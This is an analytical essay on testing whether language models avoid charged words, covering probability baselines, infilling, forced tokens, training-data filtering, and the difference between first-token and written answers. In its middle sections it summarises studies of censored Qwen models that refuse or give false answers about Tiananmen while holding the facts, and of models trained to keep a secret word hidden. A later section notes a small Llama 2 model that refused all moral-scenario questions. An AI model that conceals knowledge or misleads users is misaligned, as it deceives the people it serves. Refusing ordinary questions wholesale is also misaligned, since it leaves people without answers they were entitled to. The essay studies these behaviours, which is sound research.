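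One control word is not enough, because its probability may have changed for a reason specific to that word. Suppose five controls for the same blank have shortfalls of 1.6, 2.3, 1.9, 2.6 and 1.6 bits. Their average is 2 bits, so a target word with a shortfall of 2 bits is ordinary, and one with a shortfall of 2.5 bits is still within the range of the controls. A shortfall of 5 bits would stand out. Testers should choose the controls before they see the results, because with enough candidates they could find a set that produces almost any answer.

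Food words could provide a zero point for the whole test, which is a different use from comparing words that fit the same blank. "Cauliflower" can't complete a sentence about an immigration case, so it needs its own carrier sentences, and the effect of competing words no longer cancels out in the comparison. If foods scored 30 out of 100 in their own sentences, a score of 35 for political criticism would be little evidence of a preference.

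## What changes when the word is forced

After choosing a baseline and a set of control words, a tester still has to get each word into the sentence. On its own, a model writes "deportation" after "The family faces immediate" only some of the time, so the tester has to force the word. There are four common ways to do this, and each is suited to a different question.

| What the tester does | Question it answers |
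|---|---|
| Puts "deportation" at the blank and reads off its probability | How often would the model write this word after this text? |
| Allows only "deportation" or "eviction" as an answer | Which listed word is more probable, and by what factor? |
| Tells the model to end the sentence with "deportation" | Does the model use the word when told to? |
| Puts "deportation" at the blank and lets the model write on | What does the model write once the word is there? |

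Only reading off the probability measures inclination directly, and it does so only for the text before the blank.

### A blank in the middle of a sentence

A commenter in the frontpage thread quotes the Morgin.ai article as inviting readers to type "The family faces immediate _____ without any legal recourse" into a model and ask which word belongs in the blank. This task is infilling, the prediction of missing text at any position in a document. *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (Donahue, Lee and Liang, 2020) describes ordinary language modelling as the special case in which the missing text comes at the end. Most chatbots use autoregressive models, which work only from the preceding text. The prompt for such a model must therefore be the beginning of the text, as *Reviving Any-Subset Autoregressive Models with Principled Parallel Sampling and Speculative Decoding* (2025)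 notes.

People who read the completed sentence judge the word by the text on both sides of the blank. One participant in the thread called "financial" in the blank "some sort of violent tick". Another had already pointed out that "financial" is a reasonable continuation for a next-token predictor. The second view is better, because a noun such as "hardship" can still follow. "Financial" therefore isn't a malfunction, though this doesn't explain why Pythia and Qwen reportedly ranked the words differently after the same text.

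The chain rule offers a way to take the right context into account without asking the model a question. The probability of the whole sentence is the probability of the left context, times the probability of the word after it, times the probability of the right context after both. The left context is the same for every candidate word, so it drops out of the comparison:

p(word | left, right) ∝ p(word | left) × p(right | left, word)

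The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for missing passages of any length. In one of its examples, the gap falls between "The cat was hungry" and "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". "She ate a mouse" fills the gap well because it is plausible after the opening and makes the ending more probable.

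Here is the rule applied to the family's sentence, with invented numbers.

| Word | Probability after the left context | Probability of the right context after the word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| financial | 0.20 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| deportation | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

Given only the left context, "financial" is ten times as probable as "deportation". The right context is 100 times as probable after "deportation" as after "financial", so given both contexts, "deportation" is ten times as probable as "financial". The products are tiny because any particular run of four words is improbable, but only their ratio matters.

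The rule eliminates only the rival words that don't fit the sentence. If "eviction" had a probability of 0.05 after the left context, and the right context had a probability of 0.0008 after "eviction", the product would be 0.00004, twice that of "deportation". So a model could fill the blank with "eviction", as Claude Opus 4.7 did, without avoiding "deportation".

Any avoidance also affects the result. Suppose training has cut the probability of "deportation" after the left context from 0.02 to 0.005. Its product falls to 0.000005, which is still 2.5 times that of "financial". A tester who recorded only which word had the higher product would see no change, although the odds had fallen from 10:1 to 2.5:1.

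Comparing two words takes two runs of the model. Finding a word's actual probability requires dividing its product by the sum of the products for everything that could fill the blank. For a single token, that could take a run for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. For phrases, the number of candidates quickly becomes too large to score them all. Hu, Jain and colleagues therefore describe scoring a given text as easy, but drawing the missing part from the correct distribution as intractable.

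### Asking the model to fill the gap

Showing the model the whole sentence with the gap marked and asking for the missing word takes much less computation. Wagner and Abend's objection that this calls for a single best answer still applies, and it is also unclear whether the resulting numbers behave like probabilities.

*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) tested this by hiding two neighbouring words, taking the model's probability for one, then revealing that word and taking the probability for the other. The test was run starting with each word, and by the chain rule the two products should be equal. In the paper's toy example, a model starts with the second word and gives it a probability of 0.9, then gives the first word 0.9, so the pair has a probability of 0.81. Starting with the first word, the same model gives 0.1 and then 0.1, so the pair has a probability of 0.01, and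 at least one of the two results must be wrong.

They ran the test on seven masked models and eleven autoregressive ones from the Flan-T5 and Llama 2 families. The texts were Wikipedia articles and about 2,000 news articles from after the models' training data ended. For each model, they checked whether the differences between the two orders balanced out around zero. The differences didn't balance out for any of the 18 models on Wikipedia, or for 16 of the 18 on news.

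Those counts sound worse than they are, because most models had tens of thousands of word pairs to score, and with that many, even a slight lean is statistically significant. The median difference was close to zero for the masked models and further from zero for the autoregressive models, though the autoregressive models' differences were often less spread out. But a model could pass even if its two answers differed widely, as long as they differed equally in both directions, so the two exceptions on news aren't necessarily consistent.

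The order in which a model fills the gaps can change the words it chooses as well as their probabilities. The researchers gave RoBERTa, a masked model, the sentence "A group of ___ ___ they were well inside the designated safe zone". Its top completion was "soldiers believed" when it filled the first gap first and "police believed" when it filled the second gap first. Both make sense (the original was "friends said"), but someone testing how often models mention the police would get a different result depending on the order.

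Wagner and colleagues used a written instruction to get the autoregressive models to fill the marked gap. Their result is therefore evidence against trusting the probabilities produced this way, but not against scoring a sentence from left to right. Left-to-right scoring multiplies the probabilities in only one order, so it gives a single answer for a fixed split into tokens. The researchers also found that the chat versions of Llama 2 ranked the true words much lower than the plain versions did. A misunderstanding of the task doesn't fully explain the lower rankings, because several of the chat models correctly predicted that the answer should end after one token. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

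### Short lists

One way to exclude "financial" is to restrict the answer to a list of other words. The software ignores every word that isn't on the list and rescales the probabilities of the listed words so that they add up to one. Suppose "deportation" has a probability of 0.02 at the blank and "expulsion" has 0.005. If only those two are on the list, "deportation" gets 0.02 / 0.025, or 80 per cent, and "expulsion" gets 20 per cent.

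Reporting that the model chooses "deportation" 80 per cent of the time would be a serious mistake, because when the model writes freely, 97.5 per cent of its continuations would use a word that isn't on the list. The percentages also depend on the list. If the tester adds "eviction", which has a probability of 0.05, the share of "deportation" drops from 80 to 27 per cent, although the model hasn't changed.

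Forcing the model to choose from a list doesn't change the ratio between two words' probabilities. "Deportation" is four times as probable as "expulsion" in the full vocabulary, on the short list and on the longer one. A list is therefore suitable for comparing two wordings, and Gupta and colleagues' coin figures, which are shares of the combined probability of "heads" and "tails", are valid when read as a comparison of those two words. But a list doesn't show whether the model would use either wording. It can also hide softening completely if the probability moved to a milder word that isn't on the list, such as "removal".

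Lists are harder to enforce when words have several tokens. Hu, Jain and colleagues note that existing methods for generating text under constraints often rely on token-by-token approximations. If "deportation" and "deportees" both begin with the token "deport" but only "deportation" is on the list, software that checks the list one token at a time adds the probability of "deportees" to that of "deportation". A tester can avoid this by scoring each complete word before rescaling.

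### Telling the model which word to use

One commenter in the frontpage thread said they could accept the flinch as a measure if the prompt dictated the answer, such as by telling the model to end with "deportation". They added that this would contradict the test's framing, since the flinch is supposed to show what a model writes when nobody is steering it.

If the prompt names the word, a high probability mostly shows that the model follows instructions, or that it repeats a word it has just processed. But when the model is free to choose, "financial", "eviction" and "hardship" can all take probability from "deportation" for reasons unrelated to preference. A stricter instruction rules out more of these alternatives, but it also leaves less of the choice that the tester wanted to observe.

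Telling a model which word to use can still be informative if the tester repeats the instruction with neutral words. Suppose a model ends the sentence as told 98 per cent of the time for "arbitration" and 60 per cent of the time for "deportation", in sentences that suit each word equally well. General difficulty with instructions wouldn't explain the gap, so the gap would be fairly good evidence that the model is reluctant to use "deportation". But equal compliance wouldn't show that the model uses both words equally readily without being told to, because training can raise a word's probability after a direct instruction without raising it anywhere else.

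A compromise is to restrict the kind of answer without naming it. "Complete the sentence with one noun" excludes "financial" but still allows "deportation", "eviction" and "removal". However, Wagner and Abend's objection about single best answers applies again.

### Better sentences, and what they cost

Scoring the whole sentence is the most direct way to avoid the dilemma. The tester puts each candidate in the blank, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens from the blank to the full stop, and compares the products. This applies the two-sided rule without naming any word in an instruction.

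It requires probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which many commercial services don't offer. The words after the blank also add noise. Prins and colleagues found that much of the difference between two sentences' scores can come from words they share. The product also doesn't show which of its two factors is low. A model might give "deportation" its usual probability but then give "without any legal recourse" a lower probability after it, because the two together amount to an accusation. Reporting both factors separately, as in the table above, would show where the drop occurred.

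A simpler remedy is to write carrier sentences in which the blank comes last and few words fit. "After he lost his asylum appeal, officers took him to the airport for" is better than the family's sentence in both respects, but "his" or "a" could still come next, because nothing in the text shows that the sentence should end after one word. Scoring "deportation" together with a full stop fixes much of this, since a full stop is very improbable after "his".

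Tight sentences can also hide the effect being tested. Suppose training divides a word's odds by four. In a loose sentence where the word had a probability of 0.08, its probability falls to about 0.02, a clear drop. In a sentence so tight that the word had a probability of 0.99, its odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1, but its probability is still 0.96. A tester who compares probabilities in the tight sentence would conclude that training had little effect. Comparing odds recovers the factor of four in both cases, at least in this idealised example.

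Tight carriers are also hard to write without stock phrases or heavy hints, so they may not resemble the text in which people normally use the word.

Varying the carriers reduces the effect of any one sentence's quirks. If a word's shortfall varies between carriers with a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average over four carriers has a standard error of 1 bit, or a factor of two in probability. The standard error falls to half a bit with 16 carriers and a quarter of a bit with 64. The April 2026 test used about four per word, so its estimates for individual words could be quite uncertain even if its category averages are sound. Adding carriers doesn't correct a fault they all share. If every carrier has an adjective-shaped opening like "faces immediate", the average will have the same problem with "financial".

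The last option is to train the model for infilling. Donahue and colleagues blanked out passages and appended the missing text at the end, so that an ordinary left-to-right model processes the text on both sides of the blank before it writes the answer. But the extra training changes the probabilities the test was supposed to measure.

Hu, Jain and colleagues have a more suitable method, which trains the model to fill gaps in proportion to the original model's two-sided products. They demonstrated the general technique by asking a version of the model GPT-J for random whole numbers from 0 to 100. Its answers were far from evenly distributed. Training that rewarded any valid number removed most invalid answers but left the rest heavily skewed, while their technique reduced the KL divergence between the answers and an even distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Filling gaps in real sentences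 is much harder than generating random numbers, so a tester would have to check the trained model against exact products for a sample of words. Scoring the whole sentence with each word is easier when comparing "deportation" with three or four alternatives.

### Letting the model write on

All of these remedies concern the probability of the word. A tester can also fix the word and study what comes after it. If z is the text that follows, the chain rule gives

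p(word, z | left) = p(word | left) × p(z | left, word)

Forcing the word replaces p(word | left) with 1 and leaves the other factor unchanged. Suppose a model gives a harsh account of the government 90 per cent of the time once "deportation" is in place. If the word has a probability of 0.02, only 1.8 per cent of the model's free continuations would use "deportation" and then give such an account. The 90 per cent does describe the model's behaviour, but only after a word that the model would rarely produce here.

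A single word can greatly change the text that follows. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-3.5 answer 30 questions or prompts from each of seven sets. At each token of each answer, they swapped in up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5 per cent and sampled 30 continuations from each one. They looked for places where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly.

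One question led to the name of an actress. For the first part of the answer, the most probable outcome was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model had to write a first name. If it wrote "Robin", the rest usually led to Tunney, but it wrote "Mia", and from there the outcome was almost always the wrong actress, Mia Sara. In a mathematics problem, the decisive token was an opening bracket. With the bracket, the most common final answer was $3,528, and with the word "by" in the same place it was $504. (The right answer was 21.)

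How often this happens depends on the task and the measure. The researchers were confident of at least one abrupt change in 63 per cent of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, but in only 7 per cent of short stories, or about two out of 30. The story task is the closest of the seven to ordinary prose, although the model had to finish with one of two supplied endings, and changes in tone wouldn't register. The researchers also estimated the chance of completing an answer without sampling a token that would substantially shift the outcome. It averaged between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the task. For a simple coin puzzle it was 20 per cent, even though none of the coin answers had shown a confirmed abrupt change. The two measures clearly capture different things, so the results are better evidence that such tokens exist than of how common they are.

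The experiment also used a lot of compute, about a million tokens for each answer. Its 5 per cent threshold excluded rare words, so "deportation" would not have been among the alternatives if its probability had been 0.02.

Bigelow and colleagues conjecture that people and language models respond differently to a wrong word. A storyteller who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but accidentally says "hole", will probably correct the slip, whereas a language model might continue with a story about a hole. They exempt models that first work through a hidden chain of reasoning. If they are right, a forced word becomes part of the context the model responds to, and fluent text after "deportation" is no sign that the model had been suppressing the word.

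In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced far less probable words. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, a set of school mathematics problems and fixed the first token of its reply. On average, the most probable first token had a probability of 0.653, and the twentieth most probable had 0.000013, about 50,000 times less. When the reply began with the most probable token, 87.69 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 85.41 per cent when it began with the twentieth.

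The pattern held across nine combinations of model and problem set, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy never fell by more than 6.3 percentage points between the first and twentieth choices. Forcing a model to begin with its twentieth choice did make its replies more varied than the ones it normally produced, even with the first token removed.

The probability of 0.000013 is still a valid measure of the model's inclination, since the model would open a reply with that token only about 13 times in a million. But the experiment shows that an instruction-tuned model can have an extreme inclination against a word and still continue from it almost as well as from its most probable word. A low probability therefore doesn't show that the model can't continue sensibly from the word.

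Such an inclination can also exist without a reason. The unlikely openers included "Convert" and "Initially", which nobody would train a model to avoid. Kim and No found that the favourite first token became even more probable during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They attribute this to the method giving every token in a successful reply the same credit, which favours the most common opener because it has the most chances to appear in one. This habit could make a harmless word 50,000 times less probable than the alternative, so it makes sense to measure neutral words before interpreting a large gap as avoidance.

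It is less clear how far the result extends to charged words. Openers such as "First" and "Let" carry little meaning, whereas "deportation" determines what a sentence is about. The researchers could also check each reply against a correct answer, which a story about a family doesn't have. Base models may behave differently too. For the base version of Gemma4-31B, accuracy fell from 70.01 per cent after the most probable opener to 55.30 per cent after the twentieth most probable, while for the instruction-tuned version it stayed at about 96.6 per cent. The models in the April 2026 test were apparently base models, so a low probability there could partly reflect how poorly the model would have continued from the word.

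## Whether the word was never learned or is being withheld

A model may write a poor continuation after a word because its training text never showed where the word belongs. Or it may have learned where the word belongs and then learned not to write it there. The probability at the blank can be the same in both cases.

Suppose 1,000 sentences in a collection of text contain the same phrase, and 80 of them continue with "deportation". One developer filters out 78 of those 80. The word now follows the phrase in 2 of the remaining 922 sentences, so a model that matches the frequencies in the text gives it a probability of about 0.002. Another developer deletes nothing, and the base model gives the word a probability of 0.08. Raters then mark down replies that contain it, and preference tuning divides its odds by 40. The odds fall from 80:920 to 2:920, which is also a probability of about 0.002.

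Only the second model fits the definition of avoidance. The first copied the filtered text, a process that doesn't depend on what the word means.

The April 2026 test compared models trained on different collections of text, so its results can't show whether a model never learned a word or is withholding it. As a commenter on the article objected, a model that has seen little smut or hate speech can't start writing it at the usual level just because it no longer refuses.

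### What filtering does on its own

To find out what missing text does, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a small classifier to mark the medical tokens in educational web pages, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on those pages. In one version they dropped whole medical documents. In another they kept the medical tokens as context but never trained the model to predict them. In the most thorough version they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

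They measured the damage by how much computing power it took to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. With placeholders, matching the largest model took about one 7,000th of the computing power used to train it. With whole documents removed, it took about one 30th. Both gaps grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores in science subjects outside biology and medicine hardly changed.

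The factor of 7,000 describes a setback in computing power, not the drop in a medical word's probability. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows. If each tenfold increase lowered the average loss by 0.3 (an invented figure), a 7,000-fold setback would raise the loss by about 1.15, making a typical token in medical text about a third as probable. That average includes words like "the", so a technical term's probability could have fallen far more.

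The filtered models' answers to consumer health questions are more revealing than the scores. Rathi and Radford report that the models repeated medical words from the prompt but almost always misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A language model acting as judge rated the answers from models with token filtering about ten times lower for correctness than those of the unfiltered model (up to twenty times lower, according to one caption). Merely withholding a word would not explain this misuse. If a model never learned a word properly, it may give the word too low a probability where it belongs and too high a probability elsewhere.

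O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, studied larger models and a subject closer to the real concern, biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, used the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size, and were each trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two data filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the main pretraining collection. The milder one used a classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed.

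The filtered models scored at chance on cloze-style questions about the removed subject, with no apparent loss of general ability. A filtered model would probably assign much lower probability to words from that subject than its unfiltered counterpart would. A tester might call this difference a flinch, although no stage of training had taught the model to withhold anything.

Neither experiment measured one word's probability in a charged sentence. A blocklist could nearly eliminate a technical term, but "deportation" appears many times in any large model's training data. A filter on political or abusive text would remove some uses of the word, such as accusing a government, but news reports and legal dictionaries would still contain it.

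### Knowledge that is present and held back

The clearest published case of withholding concerns facts rather than words. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested how much information censored Chinese models such as Qwen contain about political subjects on which they refuse or deflect questions. They wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects. They then used an uncensored model's answers to compile more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could mention, and used a different model to check those facts. For a question about the symbols people in China use to remember Tiananmen, the facts included candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue.

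Two Qwen3 models answered each question ten times, and many of their answers were refusals or false claims. The strongest evidence that they had the knowledge came from further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model stated 26 per cent of the facts before this training and 73 per cent after it. The new examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned most of them earlier. It may have guessed some, such as that people light candles for the dead, but the name of a statue is hard to guess.

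The models gave more facts and refused less often when they continued plain text than when they answered in a chat. The same was true of three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Part of the gain came from the longer continuations, which had room for more facts. The plain text also introduced an unbiased speaker alongside a censored one, so the speaker changed as well as the format. Some false claims remained, but the models often attributed them to the censored speaker.

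Taking the two Qwen3 models out of the assistant's role wasn't enough to get them to state the facts. When the researchers had them write the user's side of the chat, the results got worse. One model wrote very little, and the other usually went on to write the assistant's reply, which was still censored.

The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When asked to assess one of their answers as if another model had written it, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model. This is hard to explain if they had never learned the facts.

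No technique removed all the false answers. The facts that no technique brought out might be absent from the model, or the training to withhold them might be stronger, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Failing to bring out a fact, or a word, is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned it.

Fill-in-the-blank tests usually give a model a plain fragment such as "The family faces immediate", with no chat around it. If training leads the model to withhold a word mainly in the assistant's replies, the effect may be weak in these tests. A small shortfall in the word's probability therefore wouldn't rule out a large one in a chat. When the shortfall in a plain fragment is large, the pretraining text is at least as likely to be the cause as withholding.

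### Four tests and what they predict

Absence and withholding make different predictions once the tester does more than read off one probability.

| Test | If the model never learned the word's use | If later training taught the model to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tuned model with its own base version | The probability is low in both | It is normal in the base version and low after tuning |
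| Change the speaker or purpose, but keep the subject | It stays low | It recovers in some settings |
| Train the model a little further | It recovers slowly, and only if the new text uses the word | It recovers quickly, perhaps even from unrelated text |
| Inspect the internal states while the model writes another word | The word leaves little trace | The word may be strong partway through the calculation and then fade |

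Comparing a model with its base version, using neutral control words, is the easiest of these tests and should come first. If "deportation" is already improbable in the base version, later training isn't the cause. This doesn't quite prove that the model never learned the word. Developers often end pretraining with a selected mixture of text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and a mixture full of cautious rewording could teach the model to soften its wording before any rater sees a reply.

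Changing the setting may not settle whether a word was never learned or is being withheld, because a filter on the training data can also depend on the setting. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" is a medical word in text about disease but not in text about computers. Their classifier judged each token in context, so a model trained on the filtered data could give "virus" its usual probability in computing but not in medicine. Similarly, a filter that deleted angry political posts would leave "deportation" improbable in accusations but not in a dictionary of legal terms, which is also the pattern we would expect if the model were deliberately avoiding the word.

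To tell the two apart, a tester can vary who is speaking, or to whom, without changing the subject. They could put the same accusation in a chat reply, a character's speech in a novel and a quotation from an opposition politician. In a test of this kind, the censored models gave the facts about Tiananmen in plain text but denied them in a chat. Filtering texts about Tiananmen out of the training data can't explain that difference.

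Rathi and Radford directly compared how filtered and suppressed models respond to further training. To make a suppressed model, they took an unfiltered one and applied unlearning, a technique that tries to disrupt a finished model's knowledge of a subject. They then trained it and the filtered models on medical text until each predicted such text as well as an ordinary model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, even though the unlearned model had started with a much higher loss on medical text. How low a probability starts is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to restore.

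The same comparison also shows the limits of the test. The unlearned model's advantage was only a factor of 1.5 over the model whose training had left out whole medical documents. Removing documents is a common way to filter training data, and such a small difference would be hard to detect for a single word.

Training a model on unrelated text is a better way to tell whether it never learned a word or is withholding it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had learned the biology and then received circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states when it begins to use the targeted knowledge. Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to that biology quickly undid the circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Even when trained on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, the filtered models were far more resistant to relearning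 it than the models with circuit breaking. The censored Qwen models resembled the models with circuit breaking, since they became more truthful after training on unrelated examples of honesty, and even after training on ordinary chat.

This makes it hard to explain the failed attempt to imitate Karoline Leavitt as avoidance. If the model had only been withholding the charged words, even light fine-tuning on her briefings should have brought them back. But it's also hard to explain the failure by saying the model never learned the words, because a word as common as "deportation" shouldn't need much teaching. We can't tell which explanation is right without the training settings and the words' probabilities before and after fine-tuning.

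With further training, a model may also learn charged words more easily than missing scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training text has a lasting effect on precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the text, but not on propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Using a blunt word instead of a mild one seems closer to a propensity. If so, a model that had seen few blunt sentences might quickly learn to use blunt words, and a tester would mistake that speed for a sign of withholding. The best safeguard is to train the model in the same way on a neutral word known to be equally rare, and to compare how fast it learns each word.

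### Looking for the unwritten word

A model computes its scores in a series of layers, each of which revises a list of numbers for every token. Normally the model converts only the last layer's numbers into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's numbers, which shows roughly which words the model would favour if the calculation stopped there. If a tuned model writes "removal" while "deportation" is highly probable in its middle layers, it becomes more plausible that the model learned "deportation" and is withholding it.

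In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried this on 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained each version to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about its own secret word but never writes it. The word didn't appear in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints in those conversations.

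In the version whose secret was "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability around layers 30 to 37 while the model wrote hints that didn't use it. The peaks often came at tokens such as "a" or "the". Across all 20 versions, the researchers averaged each word's probability at layer 32 over a whole reply, leaving out the words the model had written. The word with the highest average was the secret 16.5 per cent of the time. With five candidates from each of ten replies, they found the secret for 75 per cent of the versions.

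Reading the hints worked better than inspecting the model's internal states. A separate language model that saw only the hints guessed the secret at least once in ten tries for 95 per cent of the versions. Inspection added little for a secret that leaks into everything the model writes.

Those figures are probably too high as well. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues explain that they trained the models for an earlier draft without any unrelated conversation, which biased the internal states towards the secret and made the method look unrealistically effective. The 20 earlier versions were also trained only on the game, so they presumably have the same flaw. For the corrected experiment, the researchers mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat.

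When the corrected models were giving hints, a list of words from their internal states still helped a smaller model guess the secret. A list taken the same way from the original Gemma, before the secret-keeping training, did not help and sometimes misled the guesser. This shows that the clues came from the training and not from the subject of the conversation.

However, the internal methods largely failed on the guessing-game models when someone asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse without using the secret word in its calculation. These methods can therefore miss a word that a model is withholding.

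They also found that training had strongly suppressed the English token for the secret, and that the word was easier to elicit in another language. A similar check would be useful for "deportation". If the French or Spanish equivalent has a normal probability in a translated carrier sentence but the English word doesn't, the model has probably learned about the situation, and the problem is specific to the English word. That wouldn't prove withholding, since the training data might have been filtered only in English.

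The logit lens is harder to apply to ordinary writing than to a planted secret. The guessing-game model has to use its secret to produce hints, but a model can write "removal" by using a meaning that word shares with "deportation". Any plausible word may also gain probability in the middle layers and then lose it to a better word, without being withheld. The tester would therefore have to show that "deportation" loses more probability after the middle layers in the tuned model than in its base version, and more than neutral words that also lost out to another word.

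Finding that a model's internal states mark immigration as a distinct subject also would not show that the model had learned where "deportation" goes. Rathi and Radford could use their filtered models' internal states to tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as with an unfiltered model. The states were much worse for separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate familiar material from unfamiliar material.

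### Whether filtering counts as the model's avoidance

A developer may choose what to filter from the training data because of what the words mean or how readers react to them. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories do at least basic filtering for safety. If such a filter makes a model write "removal" where most people would write "deportation", users get the same softened text they might have got if raters had marked down "deportation". It seems arbitrary to call the filter's effect ignorance and the raters' effect avoidance when both follow from a decision about the same word. Inability to produce the word doesn't justify the distinction either, because the filtered model still writes it in news reports and dictionaries.

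However, avoidance is supposed to be something the model learned to do, and a model trained on filtered text has learned only to continue that text. Someone who has never heard a swear word isn't being polite by not using it. O’Brien and colleagues found a difference in behaviour that supports this distinction. When given a passage containing the answer to a question about the missing biology, their filtered models used it and answered well, so they had lacked the information but had no tendency to withhold it. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even with the passage.

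The second argument describes the model better. The first is right that the developer avoided the word, which may matter more to a reader worried about a company shaping what people read. But no set of probabilities can show that a developer filtered out a word because it was charged. Showing that requires the filter itself, or the text before and after filtering.

A word can also be both poorly learned and withheld. Rathi and Radford later trained their models to refuse health questions. The model that had learned from placeholders refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other questions notably more often. It had both a gap in what it had learned and a trained habit of refusing to discuss the subject. A charged word could have a low probability for both reasons, and removing the habit would then restore only part of that probability.

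## Whether sentence completion predicts what the model writes freely

A low probability at a blank, whatever its cause, matters to users only if the word is also missing from what the model writes for them. Some researchers therefore think testers should study that writing directly. They consider a fill-in-the-blank score at best a prediction about behaviour that nobody should rely on without checking.

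*Bias in Language Models* (2024) calls bias tests built on isolated examples "trick tests". It compared three of them with tests based on three kinds of longer writing: children's bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. All of the tests looked for gender bias about occupations, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the trick tests identified the model with the least biased longer writing no more often than chance. Seven models are too few to show that the two kinds of test are unrelated, but the trick tests would not have helped a developer choose among these models.

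### First tokens and written answers

The best-known comparison uses multiple-choice questions. A tester can take the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, or let the model write a reply and see which option the reply gives. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, did both with 414 survey questions on public issues. They tested six instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral, and repeated each question ten times with the options in different orders.

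The two answers differed 66.2 per cent of the time for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 13.3 per cent of the time for the one with 70 billion. Refusals explain much of this mismatch, since the smallest model declined to answer as many as 51.4 per cent of the questions, but a considerable mismatch remained where the models did answer. Firmly telling a model to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models, but adding an example of the answer format skewed the first-token method's choices. When the example's answer was "C", the method chose "C" about 85 per cent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32 per cent when the prompt asked for a letter and gave no example.

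These results don't refute the argument that a model's probabilities are its inclinations. An instruction-tuned model often opens with an apology or a preamble such as "Sure!", so the probability of "A" as the first token describes only the replies that begin with that letter, which may be a small minority. The table shows an invented case in which every figure is a share of all replies.

| How the reply begins | Share of replies | Chooses A | Chooses B | Refuses |
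|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| "B" | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| "Sure" | 0.62 | 0.558 | 0.062 | 0 |
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All replies | 1.00 | 0.578 | 0.122 | 0.30 |

The first token is three times as likely to be B as A, yet A is nearly five times as common as B in complete replies. Both comparisons are correct, but the first covers only 8 per cent of the replies. It is a mistake to treat the probability of a bare letter as if it described polite replies that give their answer later. Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) gives the example of a reply that starts with "As an AI model I cannot", whose first token, "As", is neither yes nor no.

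The same thing can happen in a fill-in-the-blank test. If a tester sends a chatbot "The family faces immediate" as a user message, the next token begins the assistant's reply, which may be "It looks like your sentence was cut off". The probability of "deportation" is then close to zero because the model is replying to the fragment instead of continuing it. The April 2026 test apparently used base models, which continue the fragment, but anyone who repeats it on chat models has to make sure they do the same.

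In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how consistent first-token and written answers stayed when they changed the question by misspelling words, swapping words or reordering the options. They measured inconsistency by entropy, which is zero if the answer never changes. When they reordered the options, the smallest Llama 2 model had an entropy of 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written ones. Gemma 7B had 0.87 and 0.56. Mistral 7B had 0.52 for both, and its first token matched its written answer more often than any other model's did.

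However, a model can be consistent simply by refusing to answer. The smallest Llama 2 model refused all 895 exam questions about moral scenarios, which gives no information about which option it favours. Some of the advantage of written answers may come from refusals like these.

### Whether newer models still show the gap

All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and newer ones follow formatting instructions better. The prompts in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) asked for the number of an answer option. Instruction-tuned models, especially those from the Qwen family, rarely gave invalid responses, while base models gave them much more often.

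Better compliance hasn't made first-token probabilities reliable. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families make 32 million predictions of how particular people had answered political surveys. They also checked whether the predictions stayed the same when they relabelled or reversed the options. They measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

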